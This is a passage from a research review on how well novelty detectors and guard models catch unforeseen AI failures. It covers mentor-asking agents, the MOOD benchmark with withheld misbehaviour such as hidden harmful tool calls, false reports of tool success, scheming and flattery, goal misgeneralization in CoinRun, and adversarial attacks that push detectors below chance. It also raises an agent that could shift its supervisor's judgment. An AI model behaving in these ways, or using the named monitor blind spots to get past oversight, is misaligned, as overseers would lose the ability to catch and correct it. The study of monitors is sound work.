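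The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring at a given step tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no finite limit on the number of requests, so the agent may need close supervision for a very long time. They explain that traps, from which an agent cannot recover, rule out the usual finite guarantees in environments this general. They also concede that the agent is tractable only when its set of models is very simple.

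### Agents that ask for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees an input in each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who then shows it the right action. The agent's payoff in each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. They want regret to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. To let the agent learn from similar cases, they assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action from another situation lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed number L.

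They first prove that the aim is impossible in general, even with local generalization. For any method whose share of requests approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would be safe. The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into many sections and picks the safe action in each section independently, so a request in one section gives no information about the others.

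Suppose an agent takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections, and can make at most 1,000 requests. At least 9,000 sections then have no request, and the agent has to guess there. With a typical setting of the construction, each wrong guess adds on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. The agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is about 1 in 77,000. The inputs in this proof come from one fixed distribution, with no shift and no opponent. The problem is impossible because the safe behaviour has no pattern to learn.

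Their positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition than finite VC dimension, an opponent can choose the inputs freely. If it has only finite VC dimension, no input may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, which is the same kind of cap as a quantilizer's 1/q.

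The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which it updates by asking the mentor at random moments. It also asks whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues note that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distances, so their theorem shows how a novelty detector can be part of a guarantee.

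With n features, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a request falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Without constants, logarithms and the terms for the class and the range of inputs, the requests work out as follows:

| Features | Share of steps with a request after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |

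These are worst-case upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less often. But they don't guarantee that an agent with even ten features would become independent within any realistic time.

The 2024 paper ends with the open problem of an agent that gets only one attempt and whose actions permanently change its environment. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), studies irreversible environments. Part of its argument reduces the problem of avoiding catastrophe to a standard form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which labels to request. The agent again follows its original algorithm in states close to relevant earlier requests and asks for help in the others.

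### Assumptions that a capable agent would break

The theorems all assume that the learner's set of hypotheses contains the truth. For agents that reason with probabilities, this means the initial beliefs must give the real world some positive probability, which theorists call a grain of truth. Cohen and Hutter propose using the set of all computable world-models, including probabilistic ones, which they say is large enough to make the assumption harmless.

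A set that large makes the agent impossible to run and may still leave out the real world. Comparing every model in a set takes more computation than running any one of them, so a world that contains the agent itself, or rivals of equal ability, will tend to be more complex than the models the agent can consider. Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will keep the benefits of pessimism, and they expect general progress on Bayesian reasoning to help.

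Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian reasoning because of its computational demands. Their agent still has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, which they regard as a standard assumption in learning theory. But nobody can write down such a class for a person supervising a general-purpose agent, and a class broad enough to be safe would increase both the regret and the number of requests to the mentor.

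Local generalization is also doubtful where small differences matter a lot. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a picture, so the distance between them is zero, yet a mentor who can smell the poison would serve only the safe one. Plaut and colleagues reply that inputs can be any description of the situation, not just its physical appearance, and that the agent need not know which description works. But whatever measures the distances must still use a suitable description. Plaut and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because without one the agent would have to make no mistakes, which is impossible even with finite VC dimension and capped input probabilities.

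A capable agent may also change the person it asks for help. The theorems for agents assume a mentor with a fixed policy, much as Goldwasser and colleagues assume a true rule that stays the same. Krueger and colleagues' recommender changed its users' interests without being instructed to, and an agent that works with the same supervisor for years could similarly shift that supervisor's judgment. Its requests for help would then be less useful, even if it made them just as often.

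Even an unchanged mentor may not know what to do in a situation that the agent has created. Cohen and Hutter partly anticipate this, warning that a mentor might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it alone. They therefore rely for safety on the agent's own pessimism rather than on a supervisor who watches and intervenes. But the agent still hands over control when every plan looks potentially disastrous, and the mentor must then act well and in time. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against the mentor, so their guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

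## What benchmark scores show about failures nobody foresaw

The theorems about asking for help assume that designers can write down a set of rules that contains the right one. Benchmarks do not need this assumption, because testers only have to collect unfamiliar inputs and count how many the detector flags. But testers can collect only the kinds of novelty they have thought of, and much of the safety worry concerns the other kinds. If natural-shift benchmarks measure progress on unforeseen failures, detectors that score higher on the collected kinds should also do better on the rest.

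### Why no detector suits every kind of novelty

A short calculation shows that no detector can do well on every possible novel distribution. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, say chest X-rays from a hospital that sees as many men as women. Now run two tests that both use the hospital's full mix as the familiar set. One test treats X-rays of men as the novel set, and the other treats X-rays of women as the novel set. A random X-ray from the mix is equally likely to show a man or a woman, so the average of the two AUROCs is the probability that one random X-ray from the mix outscores another. Leaving ties aside, this is one half:

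(AUROC on men + AUROC on women) / 2 = 0.5.

A detector that scores 0.75 on one test must therefore score 0.25 on the other. The same holds for any scoring rule and any way of splitting the familiar data into equal halves.

Nobody wants a detector that flags X-rays for showing men, but that preference is a judgment about which differences count, and samples from P cannot settle it. A useful detector also has to accept images outside the training data, such as the X-rays of new healthy patients. If a new disease produces only images that the detector accepts, the detector will miss every case, and the training data would have looked the same whether or not the disease existed.

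Detectors do well on benchmarks because their designers build in assumptions about which differences matter. A common assumption is that a network's internal representation of an unfamiliar object will be far from its representations of familiar ones. The benchmark score measures how well the assumption fits the novel examples that testers collected. The score is evidence about an unforeseen failure only if the assumption fits that failure too.

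### What detectors respond to

Most out-of-distribution detectors reuse a classifier that learned only to tell the familiar classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual assumptions behind these detectors are poor, because neither the classifier's uncertainty about the label nor an input's distance from the training examples reliably shows whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier that distinguishes only cars from trucks has no reason to learn what a dog looks like, and may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

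In one demonstration, a distance-based detector was tested on whether it would flag images of dogs, using a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because telling cats from dogs had never helped the network in training and its representations of the two overlapped.

Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from the representation itself. Using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of novel inputs, they trained linear classifiers on the features of both familiar and novel inputs. A real detector does not see the novel inputs in advance, yet even with this advantage the classifiers could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That seems too strong, because a linear classifier can fail where a more flexible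 one would succeed.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in the representation that worked best for a particular novel set, which raised the distance detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions differed from set to set. In one network, the 32 directions that helped the detector flag unfamiliar object classes made it significantly worse at flagging textures and wildlife photographs. Tuning a detector for known kinds of novelty may therefore weaken it against others, and a designer cannot know in advance which directions would help detect an unforeseen failure. They conclude that none of the usual remedies, including larger models, ensembles and training on examples of outliers, removes the mismatch.

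How much one detector outperforms others can also depend on how the underlying network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues broke down the variation in AUROC across their 56 networks, 21 detectors and four groups of novel sets. The novel group explained 34% of it. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector explained alone. When they left out the near sets, on which all the detectors perform poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

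Several highly ranked detectors, including ASH and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the network with the standard training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the detectors' designers had tuned them to that network. GRAM, a detector from 2020 that uses statistics from many layers, lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed, and it came second overall by average rank. If a lead can shrink when the training recipe changes and the photographs stay the same, it is weak evidence of a lead on failures nobody has collected examples of. Krumpl and colleagues also chose the settings of adjustable detectors on validation data that included some novel examples, which no one could do for an unforeseen failure.

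### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Even a detector that recognised every novel input would miss failures on inputs that look ordinary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many it would miss. They contrast novelty detection with what they call out-of-model-scope detection, which means rejecting the inputs that a given model gets wrong. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine shifted sets: three with new classes, three with ordinary changes such as blur, and three produced by adversarial attacks. Using two networks with each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

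The researchers knew which inputs were novel, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. In the scenarios with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar inputs. It caught a smaller share in the scenarios with ordinary changes and attacks, where it also rejected many inputs that the network had classified correctly. One network still classified 80% of images correctly after a brightness change that cut its accuracy by about 13 points, and it is unclear whether those images should count as novel.

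The result also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of familiar inputs and always wrong on new classes. In a test with 10,000 inputs of each kind, it makes 600 errors on familiar inputs and 10,000 on novel ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel, the classifier makes 5,994 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on novel ones, and the perfect detector catches less than 2% of them. Designers may still care most about those 100 errors if those are the ones likely to lead to disaster.

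Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that scoring them on novelty gave different results from scoring them on errors. The detector that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at catching novel inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found an extreme case of the same difference. GRAM separated novel inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 90, but it scored 50, which is chance, at separating the network's wrong answers on familiar inputs from its right ones. The Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline scored 85 on that second task. It scored 91 at separating novel inputs from familiar ones the network had classified correctly, but only 68 at separating them from familiar ones the network had misclassified.

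Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This would reward monitors for doing what safety requires, but it would not by itself reveal unforeseen failures. Counting errors requires knowing the right answers, which a tester can supply only for inputs that somebody has already collected.

As Hendrycks and Mazeika warned, rising scores may also reflect better models rather than better detectors. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They scored several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then computed the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. For vision models, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy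 as the measure of capability. Its correlation was 0.98 with scores on ImageNet-A, the fixed set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and −0.42 with robustness to an attack computed separately for each model.

Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection because they thought it lacked well-established benchmarks, so their results are not direct evidence about novelty detectors. They note that researchers in this field commonly compare detectors on the same model, which controls for capability, but warn that such norms tend to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular. Krumpl and colleagues' results give some reason to think that novelty scores don't just measure capability, since the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC across all their networks was only 0.04. But those networks all had the same architecture, and the result may differ for larger models.

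*Safetywashing* compares two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 for language models and 0.99 for vision models, while root-mean-square calibration error had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.15. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so it improves as models become more accurate even if their calibration does not improve. A novelty metric that depends partly on the classifier's accuracy could likewise rise even if the model got no better at detecting novelty.

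### Seven withheld kinds of misbehaviour

A more direct test is to withhold whole kinds of failure from a monitor's training and then check whether the monitor flags them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark of this kind for large language models. Developers often run a guard model alongside a chatbot to label each conversation safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that researchers would struggle to find a failure new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a deliberately narrow set.

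The set contained 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, built on prompts from a public dataset. One language model wrote replies with a specified degree of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the replies were. The set left out seven kinds of failure. Four involve unusual prompts: jailbreaks, insecure code and two forms of deception about software tools. In one form, the assistant uses tools that do not exist or reports success after an error. In the other, it makes a harmful tool call, such as emailing the user's data to someone, without mentioning it. The other three kinds pair ordinary prompts with strange replies, in which the assistant flatters the user to an extreme degree, subtly steers the user into harm, or reveals a hidden plan in its written reasoning.

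Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged. If a monitor's scores did not distinguish a kind of failure from ordinary safe conversation, its recall on that failure would be about 1%.

They combined the guard model with novelty detectors. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, on average per token, under a language model trained on the safe conversations. Another uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation is from the safe training conversations in the guard model's internal representation, adjusted for how much those conversations vary in each direction. The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the novelty score. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on the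 familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they did not use the withheld kinds to set it.

These are the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | Guard model and both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Steering the user into harm | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
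| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that recall rises from 39% to 45%, but their averages include the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, as one can check by adding up the columns. For the withheld kinds alone, recall rises from 31% for the guard model to 39% for the best combination. That gain is slightly larger, but both recall figures are lower.

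Almost all of the gain from using both detectors comes from four kinds of failure, and the guard model alone already caught more than a third of the conversations in each. For insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The guard model's recall on insecure code and on deception about missing or failed tools was below 1%, which is lower than the rate at which it flagged ordinary safe conversations. Of the withheld kinds, these least resemble the harms in its training set, so they are the best stand-ins for a failure that nobody foresaw.

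Feng and colleagues examined why the detectors failed there. Perplexity detects flattery because the improbable words run through the whole reply. When an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging over the conversation hides them. Mahalanobis distance had a different problem. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line in the guard model's representation, from safe to unsafe, and some of the withheld kinds lay along it too. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's representation can lose distinctions that did not matter in training, as happened to the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' network.

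They also tried an ensemble of five guard models, similar to the KWIK idea of comparing several rules that fit the same data. Its recall averaged 37.1%, no better than a single model's, because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. A model prompted to judge conversations against written principles had the best recall on hidden tool calls, 14.7%, but it caught only half of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Versions built on the five other base models caught nothing at the 1% threshold.

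A guard model trained on enough kinds of failure might start to recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a model on six of the seven withheld kinds and testing it on the seventh. They compared it with six models, each trained on one of those six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. This comparison separates the benefit of diversity from the benefit of training on one similar kind. For scheming, the model with diverse training caught 82% and the six models together caught 58%. For hidden tool calls, the figures were 41% and 24%. Diverse training didn't help with flattery, where the figures were 58% and 59%, and it did worse on jailbreaks, at 61% and 69%. For insecure code, both figures were below 2%.

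#### What the extra alarms cost

Feng and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless novelty by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 98.4%. Mahalanobis distance did the most to catch withheld failures, yet it missed more than 90% of the conversations in which an assistant deceived the user about tools, where the deception changes only a small part of the text rather than all of it, as an unfamiliar language does.

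After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, its false alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6% and its average recall stayed at 44.8%. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove harmless false alarms once they have checked them. That is reasonable for a language, which developers can recognise and sample. Feng and colleagues did not test harmful conversations in Swahili, so the result does not show whether the repaired detector would still catch those.

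The extra false alarms on unfamiliar conversations matter because a fairly small change in the guard model's threshold would give about the same gain in recall. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues report that the guard model alone reaches 44.1% recall if it may flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, almost the same as the 44.8% it reaches at 1% with Mahalanobis distance. If one conversation in a hundred is harmless but as unfamiliar as Swahili, the combined monitor's overall false-alarm rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4%, or about 2%, and its advantage over the guard model almost disappears. The same appendix gives the combined monitors' recall at 1% as 43.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% with both detectors, slightly lower than in the main results, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

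#### Larger models

Feng and colleagues repeated the test on three sizes of two model families. In the Qwen2.5 family, the guard model's recall without detectors rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. With both detectors, it rose from 36.7% to 43.5%. The smallest model with both detectors therefore did about as well as the largest without them, which is about 20 times its size. Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger models.

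The Gemma 2 family gives less support for this trend. With both detectors, recall rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion, where the detectors added only 0.4 points to the guard model's recall. Feng and colleagues suggest that the largest model may have needed different training settings. Even if so, the evidence for the trend comes mainly from three Qwen models. In both families, recall on insecure code with both detectors was no more than 0.6% at any size.

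### A wrong goal in CoinRun and Maze

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* describes the other close test, in which an agent plays CoinRun, a video game where it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right. In the test, the coin appears in a random place, and the agent usually jumps over it and keeps going right. The agent learned the wrong rule because the training rewards fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", just as the tank photographs could be sorted by type or brightness.

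Plaut and his co-workers let the agent ask a second agent for help. They had trained this second agent on levels with randomly placed coins, so it stood in for a supervisor who knows what to do. They ran each rule for when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared rules at equal rates of asking, so that a rule wouldn't look good simply because it made the agent ask more often.

Five of the rules were based on uncertainty in the agent's choice of action, such as a low probability for its preferred move. All five beat never asking, but the agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training, and by then it had already made the mistake. The misplaced coin was a natural shift, since its position did not depend on the agent, but the uncertainty rules reacted mainly to a situation the agent had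 caused, which was arriving at a wall with no coin.

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a dedicated novelty detector, which they trained on observations from the original levels. It did better with the agent's internal representation than with the raw image, in which the coin takes up only a few pixels. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the novelty detector, and clearly better than all the rules based on uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random asking works because it brings in help before the agent has passed the coin. The novelty detector also asked throughout the level, and they found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

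To find out what a good rule could achieve, they trained two rules directly on the test levels, which no real designer could do. Both did far better than every other method. The rule that saw the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it was not. The rule that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and on 13.4% when it was not. This second rule had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation does not capture the coin at all. The coin never affected what the agent needed to do in training, so a detector that relied on the representation could not detect that the coin had moved.

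In his research agenda, Plaut reports a similar result from later experiments on CoinRun and on a maze game in which agents also learn the wrong goal, though the full paper was not yet public when he wrote. Having an agent ask for help after it had worked on a level for a while without solving it worked better than using sophisticated novelty detectors. This simple rule uses no information about what is unusual in the level. Because it can act only after some time has passed, it helps when failure wastes a minute, but it would be useless if the agent's first mistake were irreversible.

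*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, with several kinds of environment, that tests how well an agent decides when to hand control to an expert. The agent never meets the expert during training, and the environment has changed by test time. This is a fairer setting for studying unforeseen failures than one in which the agent can practise asking for help.

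### Whether a withheld failure is an unforeseen one

In both tests, the researchers withheld from the system a kind of failure they knew about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco had already given the first explicit demonstrations of agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal, and the mentor experiment used the CoinRun levels from that paper. Feng and colleagues drew their seven kinds of failure from published incidents and earlier research. None of these failures is an unknown unknown by the definition used here, because designers anticipated all of them.

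Withholding known failures from the training data is still a useful test, because a detector that misses them is unlikely to do better on failures its designers could not have foreseen. The poor results on insecure code, tool deception and the misplaced coin are therefore fairly strong evidence against relying on these detectors. The good results are harder to interpret, because the researchers' knowledge can influence the test in several ways.

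One way is through the design of the detector. For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues had to choose which model's representation to use and how to combine it across the words of a conversation. They report recall on the withheld kinds for six versions. Five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, less than two points above the guard model alone. The sixth, which they use in their main results, reached 44.8%. They say they chose it because guard models learn to sort conversations using the last token, a reason that does not depend on the scores. But if the scores did influence the choice, the withheld kinds affected the detector's design, and most of its gain could be due to that.

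Which kinds of failure are withheld also matters. Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search the training data for each of the seven kinds, and it usually found very few matches. The largest share was 7.8%, for replies that steer the user into harm. They attribute most of the matches to the judge's mistakes. Still, the guard model caught this withheld kind most often by a wide margin, as one would expect if it were the least novel of the seven. The underlying language models had also been trained on text about jailbreaks and flattery before any safety training. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training, and the guard model's low recall supports this.

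A failure that researchers found by accident would be closer to an unforeseen failure than one they constructed. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes one that it says came from "in the wild", unlike its constructed examples. An agent had to visit marked places in the right order, and a partner that knew the order was sometimes present. The agent received rewards only for its own visits, but it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Nobody had designed the task to produce this behavior. But the researchers then tested for the flaw by introducing partners that moved at random or took the worst possible order, and they had to understand the flaw before they could build that test.

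Neither MOOD nor CoinRun contains test cases chosen to evade the detector. The coin's position is random, and the MOOD conversations were fixed before any monitor scored them. People devised the jailbreaks to get past other models' safety training, but nobody searched for jailbreaks that these monitors would miss. The recall figures therefore measure how often monitors catch failures that were not selected to evade them.

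To settle whether benchmark scores predict performance on unforeseen failures, researchers would need failures that nobody connected with the detectors had chosen. They could score about thirty detectors on standard benchmarks, then freeze the detectors and their thresholds. Over the following year, other people would collect kinds of failure that first came to light after the freeze, using incident reports and users' complaints, along with unusual but harmless inputs from the same period. The researchers would then run the frozen detectors on everything and check whether those with higher benchmark scores caught more of the new failures at the same overall false-alarm rate. They would also compare the detectors with random flagging and a simple time rule.

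Such a test would need many kinds of failure, however many examples it had of each. MOOD has more than 10,000 unsafe conversations of withheld kinds, but they cover only seven kinds. On Gemma 2 9B, the monitor with both detectors flagged more than half of the conversations in four of the seven. Even if those seven were a random sample of future failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share of kinds that the monitor would catch this well runs from about 18% to 90%. Testers would need about a hundred kinds to narrow the interval to ten points either way. They would also miss any failure that nobody had noticed, unless they audited a random sample of conversations that no monitor had flagged and no user had complained about.

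## How detectors fare when someone searches for their misses

Collecting enough new kinds of failure to test detectors on ones nobody foresaw would take years. It is quicker for researchers to search for a detector's misses themselves. They take a detector that does well on natural novel images, look for altered images that it gets wrong, and compare its scores before and after the search. If natural-shift benchmarks measure progress in the strong sense, the detectors that score highest before the search should also score highest after it.

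Most of these studies let the searcher change the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which range from 0 to 255, by at most a few steps. People cannot see a change of one step, which papers write as 1/255. Eight steps is a common limit for small images, and people can still recognise the object after a change of that size. To a system trained on traffic signs, an altered photograph of a mailbox is just as novel as the original, so a detector that flags one should flag the other.

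An attacker can cause a miss by making a novel image look familiar to the detector, or a false alarm by making a familiar image look novel. A false alarm might lead a car to disregard a real stop sign. Under attack, AUROC can fall far below the chance level of 50, and a score of 0 means that every novel image in the test looked more familiar to the detector than every familiar one.

Results also depend on what the searcher knows. In these studies, adaptive attackers usually have full access to the network. In a non-adaptive attack, researchers search only for images that the classifier mislabels, then run the detector on those images.

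### Adaptive attacks from 2020 to 2022

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, ran adaptive attacks with a limit of one step. They tested each of three familiar image sets (German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) against six novel sets, such as textures and indoor scenes. They altered both the familiar and novel images.

On CIFAR-10, the best existing detector used a network that had also been trained on a large collection of outlier images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it let through 4% of novel images before the attack and 99% after it. Chen and colleagues then proposed ALOE, which trains the network on familiar images and outliers, both altered to mislead it as much as the limit allows. On natural images, ALOE and the earlier detector had the same AUROC, 98.55. Under attack, ALOE scored 92.7 and the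 earlier detector 34.3, although ALOE still let through 42% of the novel images.

Detectors built on stronger networks than those of 2020 also scored much lower on altered images. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer that had learned from a much bigger photograph collection before training on CIFAR-100. The novel images came from CIFAR-10, which looks so similar that people score only about 96. A detector using Mahalanobis distance scored 98.0, but when Fort altered 128 novel images by at most one step, its score fell to 41.3. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an image's distance from the familiar data as a whole, scored slightly lower before the attack but 71.8 after it. Detection with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fell from 94.7 to below 10.

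Later in 2022, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier tests of the defences had used changes that were too small or attacks that ignored the detector. They allowed changes of up to eight steps, used eight novel sets and altered both the familiar and the novel images. Nearly every defence did worse than chance on CIFAR-10, including versions of ALOE that they had trained for the larger changes. Their own method, ATD, trains a separate network to distinguish familiar from novel images, partly on altered examples. Under attack, it scored 69.3 on CIFAR-10 and 55.3 on CIFAR-100.

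These are some of the results from the three studies:

| Familiar images and limit | Detector | Natural AUROC | AUROC under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one step | Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline | 91.6 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one step | Best existing detector, trained on outliers | 98.55 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one step | ALOE | 98.55 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one step, novel images only | Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 98.0 | 41.3 |
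| CIFAR-100, one step, novel images only | Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps | Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps | ALOE, trained for eight steps | 84.3 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps | ATD | 94.3 | 69.3 |

As the weak version of the natural-shift view predicts, a detector's score under adaptive attack can't exceed its natural score, because the searcher can always leave an image unchanged. The strong version requires detectors with higher natural scores to also score higher under attack, and these studies give it little support.

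Chen and colleagues tested nine methods on each familiar set. The rank correlation between the methods' natural AUROC and their AUROC under attack is 0.67 for traffic signs, 0.33 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for CIFAR-100. Compared with the baseline, training on outliers raised AUROC under attack from 73 to 96 on traffic signs, with a small natural gain. On CIFAR-100, it raised natural AUROC by 16 points but AUROC under attack only from 2.4 to 2.9.

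The detectors that did best on natural images were among the worst under an eight-step attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried four detectors on a vision transformer, and all of them scored above 95 on natural images and 2.5 or less under attack. Three detectors on a network trained to resist attacks scored 77 to 88 on natural images and 26 to 37 under attack. Both groups did worse than chance under attack, so neither would be much use against such an attacker.

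Fort found one change that helped on both measures. Averaging the relative Mahalanobis scores of two networks raised AUROC under attack from about 69 to 78.6 and the natural score from about 97.0 to 97.7. The two kinds of progress can therefore occur together, but the small natural gain gave no indication of how much the result under attack would improve.

Rank correlations over nine methods are rough, and many of the natural scores are so close that a few tenths of a point decide the order. This closeness also makes it harder to predict robustness from natural benchmarks, because the leading detectors' scores have almost no room left to differ.

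### Attacks that ignore the detector

Non-adaptive tests are easier to run, but they can make a detector look much safer than it is. The original evaluation of a defence called OSAD used only attacks on the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier in the same way, OSAD detected novel images with an AUROC of 81.3. When they attacked the detector instead, its AUROC was 54.4.

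In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues ran non-adaptive tests on 16 detectors that attach to a trained classifier. They altered familiar photographs until the classifier mislabelled them, then checked whether the detectors could tell the altered photographs from the originals. The main attacks were limited to eight steps for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

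Against one standard attack on an ImageNet network, 12 of the 16 detectors scored below 6. They rated the altered photographs as more familiar than real ones, presumably because the attack had made the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. The two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance scored 99.95 and 95.2. But against a simpler attack, which fooled the classifier slightly less often, the first fell to 52.9, which is about chance, and the second to 73.3.

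Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag these images. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign is still a photograph of a stop sign, so the detector should accept it. They found that detectors flagged at most 13% of such images on their CIFAR networks, and took this as confirmation. Lorenz and colleagues count the same behaviour as failure. The disagreement resembles the one over whether detectors should catch novel inputs or a model's errors, since the altered image shows nothing new but the classifier gets it wrong. A low score on such a test is evidence that the detector misses errors, but it is little evidence about whether an opponent could get a truly novel object past the detector.

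Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to do well on natural shift or on attacks but rarely on both, though they did not report natural scores for their 16 detectors. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports both natural and attacked scores for its own detector and 15 existing ones, on four ImageNet networks. Its detector combines three signals from the classifier: the overall strength of its raw outputs, how close it is to changing its answer, and whether the answer stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. The attacked scores are averages over ten non-adaptive attacks, most of them with a limit of four steps.

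Averaged over the four networks, some of the results are as follows:

| Detector | Natural AUROC (rank of 16) | AUROC under non-adaptive attack (rank of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| CADRef | 87.1 (1) | 59.3 (9) |
| GEN | 86.2 (2) | 63.3 (3) |
| ViM | 85.4 (3) | 58.8 (10) |
| PRO | 83.8 (4) | 63.5 (2) |
| TriScore | 82.7 (8) | 65.8 (1) |
| Energy score | 80.7 (11) | 61.0 (4) |
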